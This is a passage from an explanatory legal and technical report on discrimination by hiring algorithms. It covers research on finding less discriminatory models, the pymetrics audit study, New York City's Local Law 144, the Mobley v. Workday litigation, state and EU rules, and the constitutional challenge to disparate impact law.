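What counts as reasonable would depend on the case. An employer could not cite the money it had already spent on its existing model as a defense. It would have to make any change that paid for itself, use methods that research had shown to work, and spend more where the disparity was larger.

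The best real example is Upstart, an American lender that uses machine learning. It let an independent monitor examine its model, which approved Black applicants at a significantly lower rate than white ones. The monitor tried every subset of the model's inputs and varied its settings. It treated a fairer model as performing equally well if its estimated performance fell within the margin of uncertainty around the original's.

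The monitor found several such models, but Upstart replied that they would reduce accuracy too much. By then the work had taken most of two years, and Upstart had already changed its model. Black and colleagues reasonably infer that a company can search more cheaply while building a model. The dispute also suggests that the parties should agree on how much loss of accuracy is acceptable before the search starts.

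### Finding an alternative, or ruling one out

Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, turn the search into an optimisation problem. Given a lender's current model *f*₀, their program looks for a model *f* that

minimises gap(*f*), subject to FNR(*f*) ≤ FNR(*f*₀) and FPR(*f*) ≤ FPR(*f*₀).

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reliable borrowers whom the lender refuses, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of defaulters whom it approves. Requiring only equal accuracy would not protect the lender, because an equally accurate model could refuse fewer reliable borrowers but approve more defaulters.

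The program covers only linear models, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a cut-off. It records whether a model misclassifies each person and searches exhaustively for the best weights. It either returns a fairer model or proves that no linear model using those inputs is fairer. If it runs out of time, it gives limits on how small the gap could be.

Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits on three public datasets and found a fairer model in every one. In 15 of the audits, the improvement persisted on new data. In one audit, the original model's rate of wrongful refusals was 13.9 percentage points higher for people with short credit histories than for other people. The alternative reduced this gap to 3.3 points and made slightly fewer wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals overall.

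Some of the other results look too good. One audit used about 200 people from the German credit data and 56 inputs. The alternative program refused none of the reliable borrowers, whereas the original refused 36% of them. With so many inputs and so few people, a program can fit quirks of the sample that don't hold for other borrowers.

A proof that no alternative exists also has limits, because it applies only to the data the program was given. If the haulage firm supplied only licence status, the program would show that the licence rule was the best available, even though other information about the drivers would support a better one.

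### What a court can learn from past data

If a court compared models only on past records, it would find a less discriminatory alternative in almost every case. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) show this in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* with an absurd rule. A claimant takes two sets of records, those the employer used to build its model and those of everyone who has applied since. The rule selects exactly the people in the first set who did well, and the same fraction of men and women in the second. It is perfectly accurate on the first set and has no gender gap on the second, but it is useless for future applicants.

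They therefore define an alternative by its expected performance on future applicants. A court must be able to reasonably expect the alternative to be at least as accurate as the original and to have a significantly smaller gap. No formula determines what is reasonable, though a court should be wary of a very complex model built on little data.

Timing is another difficulty. Suppose two models looked equally good when the employer chose between them, but later applications showed that the rejected one would have had a smaller gap. The employer then has a good reason to switch models, but can't reasonably be blamed for its original choice. Title VII may already account for this, since an employer is liable at this step only if it refuses to adopt the alternative.

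An employer might also argue that accuracy makes a gap mathematically inevitable. Laufer and colleagues measure a model's usefulness as the share of good candidates it selects minus λ times the share of unsuitable ones, where λ reflects how costly a bad choice is. They prove that decisions with no gap and at least the same usefulness exist if, and only if, the model's usefulness is no higher than

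*U*\* = 1 − min(*n*₁/*n*₊, λ*n*₂/*n*₋) × (*r*₁ − *r*₂).

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two groups, *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the shares who would do well (with *r*₁ the higher), and *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the total numbers who would and would not. If 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women would do well and λ is 1, *U*\* is 0.8, which corresponds to 90% accuracy. If an employer's model is right 75% of the time, equally accurate decisions with a smaller gap are therefore mathematically possible. But the proof assumes that somebody knows in advance who will do well, so it does not show that the employer could have found those decisions.

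Finding the least discriminatory model can take more computation than is feasible. Laufer and colleagues show that a developer with full information could still get as close to it as they liked in a reasonable time. They also tried a crude search, which retrained a model on random samples of the data and picked the fairest of 100 versions. This narrowed the gap of one type of model by about one percentage point on the census data, with a slight gain in usefulness, but made no significant difference on the much smaller German dataset.

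Even in the successful case, the chosen version was the fairest of the 100 on new data only 37% of the time. Anyone who searches in good faith will therefore sometimes reject a model that later turns out to be fairer. Punishing companies for this, as some scholars have suggested, would discourage them from searching.

### When a search may stop

A company could go on retraining for ever. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, offer a rule for when to stop:

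1. Choose the smallest reduction in the gap that would justify the cost of training one more model.
2. Train a model, discard it if it does not meet the business's needs, and note the smallest gap so far, *u*.
3. After *t* models, calculate *u* × [1 − ((*t* − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(*t* − 1))].
4. Stop when the result is below the figure chosen in the first step.

The part in square brackets is an upper limit on the chance that the next model will beat the best so far. If it does, it can improve on it by at most *u*, because the gap cannot fall below zero. If δ is 0.05, the limit holds throughout the search with 95% probability.

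Suppose the best model has a gap of eight percentage points and the company would pay to keep searching for an average improvement of at least 0.1 points. After 101 models, the formula gives an improvement of 0.6 points, so the company keeps searching. If the gap stayed at eight points, it could stop after about 770 models. Training that many small models is cheap, since each cost Hays and colleagues about $0.00004, but larger models cost far more.

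They tested the rule on American data about incomes, employment and mortgages. The gaps of models trained in the same way often differed by about 20 points, but their accuracy usually differed by less than five. After about 60 models, training one more would narrow the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point on average. In several tests, fewer than ten models were enough. Following the rule generally meant training tens of models more than necessary.

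The company chooses the figure in the first step, so a company that cares little about fairness can stop early. Hays and colleagues point out that an outsider can infer from the stopping point how little the company valued a smaller gap. The guarantee also covers only one way of training, so the haulage firm cannot use it to decide whether to collect different information.

### The applicants nobody hired

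These searches depend on knowing who would have done well, but an employer learns this only about the people it hires. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, propose a test for alternatives that allows for the missing outcomes. They judge a model by its errors in each of two groups and by a measure of unfairness between the groups. If another model does better on one of these measures and no worse on the others, the current model is not on what they call the fairness-accuracy frontier.

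One version of the test assumes that, among applicants with the same recorded facts, selection is unrelated to how well they would perform. Recruits can then represent similar applicants who were not hired. The haulage firm hires one in two licence holders and one in ten other applicants, so it would count each licensed recruit twice and each unlicensed recruit ten times.

The firm's unlicensed recruits include an average of 0.5 good male drivers and two good female drivers a year. Multiplying these figures by ten gives five men and 20 women. Adding the licensed recruits gives the true totals of 50 good male drivers and 50 good female drivers, although the firm's staff records make the men look slightly better. The method fails if the firm stops hiring people without a licence, or if managers choose the unlicensed applicants who seem most promising for reasons they do not record.

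The other version assumes nothing about how people were selected and tests whether any possible set of missing outcomes would put the current model on the frontier. If none would, Liu and colleagues can construct a model that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were. An employer would welcome that model, but it might not help a claimant, who needs one that narrows the gap.

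### A work sample, and what "equally effective" means

The haulage firm would gain more from a new source of information than from rearranging its records. Suppose it asks applicants to drive a lorry around its yard. Whatever their sex, 80% of those who would do the job well pass this work sample, and so do 20% of the others. So 40 good drivers and ten others pass from each group. The firm draws its 60 recruits at random from these 100 people.

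| Average result | Licence rule | Work sample |
|---|---|---|
| Men hired | 34 | 30 |
| Women hired | 26 | 30 |
| Good drivers hired | 40 | 48 |
| Recruits without a licence | 10 | 21 |

The last row assumes that the test is equally reliable for people with and without a licence. It matters because the firm has to train the extra 11 recruits.

If a test costs $200 and training costs $4,000 a person, the work sample adds $84,000 a year to the firm's costs. The firm hires eight fewer poor drivers, so the change pays for itself if each poor driver costs at least $10,500. The firm could instead test applicants in random order and stop once 60 had passed, which would take 120 tests on average. The break-even cost would then fall to $8,500 per poor driver. A claimant who did not know the firm's costs might never suggest this, which is a practical argument for making employers search for less discriminatory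 alternatives.

If poor drivers cost the firm only $5,000 each, the work sample finds better drivers but loses money. American law is unclear on whether it would still be an "equally effective" alternative. In *Wards Cove*, the Supreme Court counted cost against an alternative, but Congress set that ruling aside. Black and colleagues report that some courts still require an equally effective or equally valid alternative, while the EEOC in 2023 suggested a "comparably effective" one. In *Lorillard*, the court held that avoiding extra administrative costs does not justify a discriminatory practice. Other courts have rejected alternatives because they were expensive, particularly when it was unclear that they would reduce the disparity.

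Small losses of performance are just as difficult to deal with. A cheaper test that passed 65% of good drivers and 35% of the others would give the firm 39 good recruits instead of 40. This number varies by three or four from year to year by chance, so someone using the Upstart monitor's approach might call the two methods equivalent. That is sensible when nobody can tell which is better, but an employer with less data has a wider margin of uncertainty, so a worse alternative can still qualify.

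Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 people in and around American lending for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) and found no common standard. A few companies trained thousands of models and chose the fairest within 1% or 2% of the best performance, while others accepted no loss in performance. One interviewee asked why a lender that lets a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it would not accept the same loss to reduce a disparity. An employer that tolerates such a loss for convenience should also have to explain why it would not accept it to reduce a disparity.

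### From lending to hiring

Nearly all of this evidence comes from lending or from public datasets. Even the "employment" data that Hays and colleagues used record who in Alabama had a job, not whom an employer should hire. A large lender may have hundreds of thousands of records and eventually learns who repaid, whereas the haulage firm gets 60 new records a year, with performance ratings that people may dispute. Multiplicity applies to hiring too, but the size of the gains in these studies is weak evidence of what an employer would achieve.

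Lenders also have a stronger incentive to search than employers do. Federal examiners inspect lenders routinely, and interviewees said they worried more about these inspections than about lawsuits. The EEOC, by contrast, depends almost entirely on complaints. Even under inspection, many lenders only removed one input at a time and retrained the model, a method that several interviewees considered outdated. The main consumer finance regulator has since removed disparate impact from its lending rule.

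An employer that uses a general-purpose language model may be unable to retrain it, but could still compare different instructions to the model. Hays and colleagues suggest that their stopping rule could apply to such a search. The employer would first need evidence of which applicants do well.

### Using group data to search

A developer who wants to narrow the gap between men and women has to know which applicants are women. Many lenders fear that using this information is itself disparate treatment. According to interviews by Black and colleagues, some lenders keep group data from the people who build models and let a separate team test the results. One engineer said developers were told to change a model without being allowed to see what was wrong with it.

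Black and colleagues (2024) reply that choosing between models does not mean making a decision about any individual based on race. They contrast it with the university admissions programmes that the Supreme Court struck down in 2023, where race could tip the decision on a particular applicant. *Ricci* gives them some support, because it limits when employers can discard test results but still allows them to consider beforehand how to design a test that gives everyone a fair opportunity. The haulage firm would therefore be safer introducing its work sample before the next round of hiring than using it to replace the results of the current one.

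This distinction becomes less convincing as a search tries more inputs. A program that tried thousands might close the gap by rewarding membership of a women's football club. The finished model would not use sex as an input, but it would favour women much as a lower cut-off for women would. In Europe, men could argue that it discriminated against them directly. The firm can reduce this risk by requiring every input to have a plausible connection with driving.

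### The European word "necessary"

European employers already have something close to the duty that Black and colleagues propose, because they must rule out less harmful means themselves. But if courts read "necessary" literally, almost every model would fail the test, because a slightly fairer one nearly always exists. A court could avoid this by asking whether a reasonable search would have found an alternative that served the employer's aim and appreciably narrowed the gap between groups.

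A European court may also weigh the harm of a practice against its benefit, as the Court of Justice did in *CHEZ*. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025), a study of American lending law, notes that disparate impact doctrine largely lacks this step. If an American court decided that the work sample was too expensive to be equally effective, the women would probably lose. A European court could still ask whether the money saved was worth four fewer jobs for women each year.

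## Since 2023: automated hiring in audits, lawsuits and statutes

An employer has to justify a hiring algorithm only after somebody shows that it puts a protected group at a disadvantage, which is hard for an applicant to do. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan on its website. The customer cannot see the reason, or whether the bank refuses women more often than men, and the bank may not know either.

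Rejected job applicants have the same problem. Since 2023, New York City has required some employers to publish their selection rates. A study published in 2026 used the records of a company that screened applicants for many employers.

### One vendor, four million applications

The company, pymetrics, asked applicants to play 12 or 16 online games and used them to measure traits such as risk-taking, trust and planning ability. It built a model for each client by comparing at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role with people picked at random from its own database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5.

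In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,197,168 applications that 3.4 million people made for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. PopResume's artificial CVs can show how a model might behave, but these applicants were real, and employers were unlikely to consider the 42% whom pymetrics did not recommend.

Only about 40% of applicants gave their race. Among those who did, the overall rates comfortably pass the four-fifths rule, as pymetrics's own researchers had reported. The results differ when each position is tested separately.

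| Applicants | Recommended overall | Ratio to white rate | Positions analysed | Share of positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 10.6% |

A position counted as having adverse impact if its ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. When hundreds of positions are tested, some will meet both conditions by chance. Bommasani and colleagues therefore applied a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among flagged positions to 5%. This reduced the number of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants from 136 to 82. The uncorrected figure still has some legal relevance, because a claimant normally challenges one position, but a lawyer who searched hundreds of positions for the worst one would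 also need the correction.

The 82 positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants to these positions at the same rate as the most successful group, it would have recommended 11,513 more of their applications. For Asian applicants, the equivalent figure is 29,320.

Pooling hides these gaps because gaps in different positions can offset each other. Suppose the haulage firm also hires office staff and selects 34 of 100 women and 26 of 100 men. Counting drivers too, it selects 60 of 200 women and 60 of 200 men, although each job on its own fails the four-fifths rule. The Supreme Court rejected a similar "bottom line" argument in *Teal*. It would be odd to let a vendor offset one employer's rejections with another's recommendations.

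### Could the employers justify the gaps?

Bommasani and colleagues had no data on how well anyone did the job, so they could not tell whether the games predict performance. They also could not tell whether a less discriminatory alternative existed. Their results would be enough to start an investigation but not to find that an employer broke the law.

An employer that had to defend one of these models would need a validation study showing that people with higher scores later did better at work. It could not easily claim content validity, because the games are not samples of the work and traits such as trust have to be inferred.

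Pymetrics' training method does not establish this, because a model that separates current employees from random people identifies people who resemble the staff. If the haulage firm supplied its latest 60 recruits as examples, 20 of them would be poor drivers. An employer could improve the model by supplying only its best employees, but it would need a reliable way to choose them, which Albemarle lacked.

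The gaps appeared even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model before using it. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers had inspected seven models and confirmed that the company constrained them to avoid adverse impact during training. A model can pass such a test and still fail with actual applicants, so an employer has to keep checking the model while using it.

### Rejected by every employer

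Employers that buy from the same vendor may also reject the same people. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation from pymetrics. If each position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, about 3% would have been rejected from all four. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation.

The excess remained when Bommasani and colleagues accounted for each position's rejection rate. They then ran the same analysis on an earlier experiment, in which economists had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, applicants failed everywhere about as often as would be expected if the companies had decided independently. The comparison is imperfect because the experiment covered only entry-level jobs and measured whether employers called back. Still, it suggests that a shared vendor makes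 repeated rejection more common.

One explanation is that people play the games once and pymetrics reuses their results for 330 days. The study also cannot rule out that those who failed everywhere were poor candidates. But when pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models for the researchers, even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 of them. So none of these applicants was unsuitable for everything, at least by the vendor's own standard. An applicant would need to submit about 25 applications to bring the chance of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions were independent.

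An employer has to justify its model only for its own job, so 25 employers could each reject the same applicant using a defensible model.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in advance that it uses the tool.

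For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates an "impact ratio", the same ratio used in the four-fifths rule, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law does not require an audit by age or disability, and it sets no minimum ratio. If the haulage firm screened drivers in New York with a machine-learning model that produced its usual results, it would publish a ratio of 0.76 and could go on using the model. The audit would not test whether the model selected good drivers. Title VII and the city's discrimination law still apply, so the published figure could help someone bring a claim, but the firm would not have to prepare its defence in advance.

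For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the overall median. This can miss a large gap in who gets selected. Suppose men and women apply in equal numbers, their scores follow bell curves of the same width, and men's average is a quarter of a standard deviation higher. About 55% of men and 45% of women will score above the median, a ratio of 0.82. If the employer interviews only the top 5%, it will choose about 6.3% of the men and 3.7% of the women, a ratio of about 0.6.

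Auditors may also use data that a vendor has collected from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's example appears to pool all the data across positions. Such an audit would have given pymetrics a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants and missed the 82 positions. They recommend measuring each position separately, which is how the Uniform Guidelines already work.

In a 2024 study of New York City's Local Law 144, Lucas Wright and colleagues had the websites of 391 employers checked by 155 students, who found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool replaces human judgment or substantially assists it, and the city's rules define this narrowly. A tool is not covered if at least one other factor counts as much as its output and the output cannot overrule a human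 conclusion. Employers decide for themselves whether they are covered, and an outsider usually cannot check, a situation Wright and colleagues called "null compliance".

The city has also done little to check compliance. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, the New York State Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that enforcement had been "ineffective". Officials had misdirected complaints and reviewed published audits superficially. The city found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The city has agreed to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations. Penalties reach $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

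### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday and got none of them. Some rejections arrived within hours. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, reports that Mobley's CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college that his lawyers say could have indicated his race. It also reports that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024.

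The first question was whether Title VII applies to a software company that hires nobody for these jobs. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, decided that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that it finds candidates for employers. But she accepted that Workday could be its customers' agent if they had delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). She dismissed the intentional discrimination claim and let the disparate impact claims continue.

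In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over can join. More than 15,000 have done so. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that Mobley had to meet only a low standard at this stage. He had to allege a common policy, and the use of Workday's recommendation system to "score, sort, rank, or screen" applicants was enough.

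Workday then argued that job applicants cannot bring disparate impact claims about age, which Lin rejected in March 2026. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* treats the argument as weak, but two federal appeals courts outside California have accepted it. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July Lin refused to let Workday appeal the question before the rest of the case is finished.

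In June 2026, Lin let the applicants continue with claims under California law, including for jobs in other states, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters. The lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she also allowed one applicant to argue that the software can infer poor health from signs such as medical leave. Lin dismissed another applicant's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the applicant had added it without permission.

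These rulings do not decide whether Workday's tools disadvantage anyone or whether any disadvantage is justified. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, quotes Workday as saying that its technology looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits. That would answer a claim of direct discrimination, but not necessarily one of indirect discrimination. Duke Power's diploma rule was also based only on a qualification, and the company lost because it could not connect the diploma with the work.

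The applicants may not be able to prove even the first step. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over the results of its own bias tests. Attorney-client privilege protected the results because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday also did not have to produce its customers' records of applicants, because it had no legal right to demand them from the customers. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by the same lawyers, reports that some of those customers had meanwhile told the applicants to ask Workday.

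The ruling on bias tests gives companies a reason to test through their lawyers, because bad results then stay private. But if Workday wanted to use the tests later to defend its tools, it would probably have to disclose them.

In September 2026 the applicants asked Lin to certify classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to decertify the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments. The case involves three features that two companies built, and each customer decides whether to switch them on. Workday says there is no evidence that the features ever scored most of the 15,000 people. The applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data they had obtained did not include it. Workday adds that people reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the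 112 employers that had switched on a feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

This last argument is weaker than it sounds. Nearly everyone who applies for many jobs gets rejections, so reports of rejection from both sets of employers are little evidence of how selection rates compared. Testing whether the features made a difference would require comparing the selection rates of older and younger applicants when employers used the features and when they did not. The lack of age data is a more serious problem for the applicants, although they are hardly to blame for all of it.

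Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Whatever she decides, justification will come later. Workday would then need to prove business necessity for the race and sex claims, but only a reasonable factor other than age for the age claim, which 15,000 people have joined. Title VII also requires a practice to be job related "for the position in question", and a matching program might suit accountants but be useless for lorry drivers. Workday uses these differences between jobs to argue against a class action, but they would also make it harder to justify its tools for thousands of different jobs with a single defence.

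No American court appears to have ruled yet on whether a hiring algorithm with a disparate impact is justified. In 2023 the EEOC settled a case against iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, for $365,000, but that case alleged direct discrimination. The agency had accused the company of programming its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, which applicants filed in California in January 2026, relies on consumer-reporting law and concerns whether the company disclosed its scores properly. In Europe, the Bologna court considered justification in the Deliveroo case, which was about allocating shifts, but Deliveroo offered too little evidence for the court to test.

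### Which defence do the new state laws keep?

While federal agencies have retreated from disparate impact since 2025, several states have written rules for automated hiring. The table shows the status of these rules in December 2026.

| Law | In force | Employer's defence to a disparity |
|---|---|---|
| California's regulations | October 2025 | Business necessity, under a strict definition |
| New Jersey's rules | December 2025 | The practice is necessary for a substantial, legitimate, non-discriminatory interest |
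| Illinois's HB 3773 | January 2026 | None stated |
| Connecticut's SB 5 | October 2026 | Existing defences, but using an automated tool is not one |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Due January 2027 | None of its own; existing discrimination law applies |

California's regulations apply the state's existing discrimination law to automated systems. The employer must show that the practice has an overriding legitimate business purpose, actually serves that purpose, and is necessary for running the business safely and efficiently. It can still lose if another practice would work equally well with less effect on the disadvantaged group. A court may also consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and what it did about the results. An employer that relies on its tests in its defense will therefore find it hard to keep them secret. Employers must keep the relevant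 data for four years, which should help some future claimants avoid the difficulties that Mobley's lawyers have had.

New Jersey's rules cover disparate impact generally and treat automated hiring tools as one example. The employer must show a substantial and legitimate interest, and even then can still be liable if a less discriminatory alternative exists. This test is closer to the European one than Title VII's is, because it starts from the employer's aim instead of the requirements of the job.

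Illinois forbids employers to use artificial intelligence that has the effect of discriminating, or to use zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. The statute does not mention business necessity. Read literally, it might make every disparity unlawful. A haulage firm would then be unable to use a model that favoured licence holders, even if nobody without a licence could do the job. A court is more likely to decide that a justified disparity is not "discrimination", since Illinois courts often follow Title VII. Until a court rules on this, employers in Illinois cannot be sure what they would have to prove.

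Mills describes Connecticut's law as removing the "AI defence". Under the law, an employer cannot defeat a claim by arguing that a program, rather than a person, made the decision. That argument was never a good answer to a disparate impact claim, which does not require intent. An employer can presumably still argue that the program's criteria are necessary for the job. The state's human rights commission may consider anti-bias testing, but testing does not guarantee that an employer will win.

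Colorado has moved in the opposite direction by repealing a 2024 law that would have required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. That law never took effect, and DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that its replacement, which the governor signed in May 2026, drops this duty. Mills still attributes the duty to the new law, apparently by mistake. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law instead requires documentation and transparency, and gives people rights when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

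A new provision in Colorado could matter in disputes like Mobley's. It voids contract terms that make one party pay for another's own discriminatory use of an automated hiring tool, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). If the haulage firm bought a screening program and used it unlawfully, it could not rely on a contract to make the vendor cover all of its liability. Both companies would have a reason to find out beforehand whether the program could be justified for driving jobs.

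### The EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, systems used to recruit or evaluate workers count as high-risk. The requirements for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, the date Bommasani and colleagues give, but in May 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027. A separate ban on using AI to infer workers' emotions, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, has applied since February 2025.

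Most of the duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops the system. It must manage risks, examine its training data for possible bias, keep technical documentation, state how accurate the system is, and design it so that people can oversee it. In most cases the provider of a hiring system can assess its own compliance without an outside auditor. The employer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to supervise the system, and tell workers and applicants that the system is being used.

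The act sets no maximum gap between groups and no minimum accuracy. It contains no equivalent of business necessity or objective justification, because it leaves discrimination claims to the existing directives. An employer could comply with every duty in the act and still lose an indirect discrimination case, for example because a road test would have worked better. Failing to keep proper documentation would not prove discrimination, but it could leave the employer without evidence for its defence.

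The documents may be the act's main contribution to such cases. Where appropriate, the provider must tell employers how well the system performs for particular groups. If a model for the haulage firm simply learned to prefer licence holders, the provider might have to disclose that its predictions were right for 80% of men and 70% of women. Authorities that enforce discrimination law will be able to obtain the documentation. A rejected applicant will have a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision, but not to other applicants' results.

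The act also lets providers use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias if they meet strict conditions.

All of this applies only if the employer uses something that counts as artificial intelligence. A manager could write the haulage firm's preference for licence holders as a one-line rule, and neither the AI Act nor Local Law 144 covers rules written entirely by people. If the firm replaced a trained model with such a rule, it could avoid the audit in New York and the documentation in Europe and still hire eight fewer women than men. The ordinary law of indirect discrimination would apply either way.

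## 2009 to 2026: the constitutional challenge to disparate impact

Since 2009 some American lawyers have argued that disparate impact law, as courts usually apply it, violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, under which government may almost never treat people differently because of their race. They argue that if a statute penalises employers whose selection methods exclude too many people of one race, the government may push employers into choosing people by race to avoid lawsuits. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel adopted this argument on behalf of the federal government in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, an opinion issued on 9 June 2026.

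A neutral rule does not violate the Constitution merely because its effects are unequal. The Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that a claimant who relies on equal protection must prove a discriminatory purpose. Disparate impact claims therefore depend on statutes such as Title VII, and if a court found the statute unconstitutional, claimants could not bring the same claim under the Constitution.

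### New Haven's promotion exams

In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to captain or lieutenant. The company that wrote the exams had first interviewed officers and observed them at work.

| Exam | White candidates who passed | Black candidates who passed | Hispanic candidates who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
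| Lieutenant | 25 of 43 (58%) | 6 of 19 (32%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |

All four minority pass rates were below four fifths of the white rate. The city had to promote from among the top scorers, so none of the 15 posts then vacant could have gone to a Black candidate. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact claim. Eighteen firefighters who had passed, 17 of them white and one Hispanic, then sued the city for disparate treatment.

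In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled five to four for the firefighters who sued New Haven for discarding the results of its promotion exams. It held that the city had discarded the results because of the race of the people who did well, and that this was disparate treatment unless the city had a "strong basis in evidence" for believing that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The pass rates were not enough, because they established only the first step of a disparate impact claim. The city also needed strong evidence that the exams were not job related, or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with less effect on minority candidates, and the Court found no strong evidence of either.

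Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, would have let New Haven discard the results if it had good cause to think that the exams would fail the business necessity test. The written exam counted for 60% of the mark because an old union contract said so, and nobody had asked whether that weighting suited the work of a fire officer. Her objection is a good one, since an exam can cover the right subjects and still give them the wrong weight. Michael Briscoe, a Black firefighter who had done very well in the oral exam, later sued over the weighting when the city used the results. The city had already been sued for discarding them. In 2011 a federal appeals court let Briscoe's claim proceed.

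Justice Scalia agreed with the majority but wrote a separate opinion that no other justice joined. He thought that *Ricci* had only postponed a conflict between disparate impact and equal protection. In his view, Title VII puts a "racial thumb on the scales" because it requires employers to consider the racial results of their policies and act on them. If the government may not discriminate by race, he reasoned, it may not require employers to do so either. He suggested resolving this conflict by treating disparate impact as an evidentiary tool to "smoke out" intentional discrimination. But he doubted that the statute worked this way, because an employer can be liable even if it acted in good faith.

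### The limits set in Inclusive Communities

The Court returned to the subject in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A Texas charity complained that the state gave too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. The Court held, five to four, that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. But it warned that liability based only on a statistical gap would raise serious constitutional questions, because defendants might adopt racial quotas to protect themselves.

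The Court therefore limited disparate-impact liability. A claimant must satisfy a "robust causality requirement" by showing that the defendant's own policy produced the disparity. The defendant must be allowed to explain the valid interest the policy serves. Courts should strike down only "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers", a phrase from *Griggs*, and should prefer race-neutral remedies.

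These limits can support different tests. The majority compared the housing defence to business necessity under Title VII, but it also wrote that a defendant must prove its policy is necessary to achieve a valid interest. Lawyers who want a lenient test quote the passages about leeway, but the word "necessary" can also support a strict one.

### From Executive Order 14281 to Callais

In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*, the Justice Department and the EEOC then stopped using the theory in civil rights enforcement. In December 2025, the Justice Department also removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. Because an executive order cannot amend Title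 VII, the administration needed a legal argument for reading the statute differently.

*Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) concerned congressional districts. Congress had amended the Voting Rights Act to cover voting rules with discriminatory results, but the Supreme Court held that the relevant section imposes liability only where the circumstances create a "strong inference" of intentional discrimination. Claimants must also show that a different map would achieve all of the state's legitimate aims just as well. Justice Kagan, dissenting with two colleagues, thought this came close to requiring proof of racist motives.

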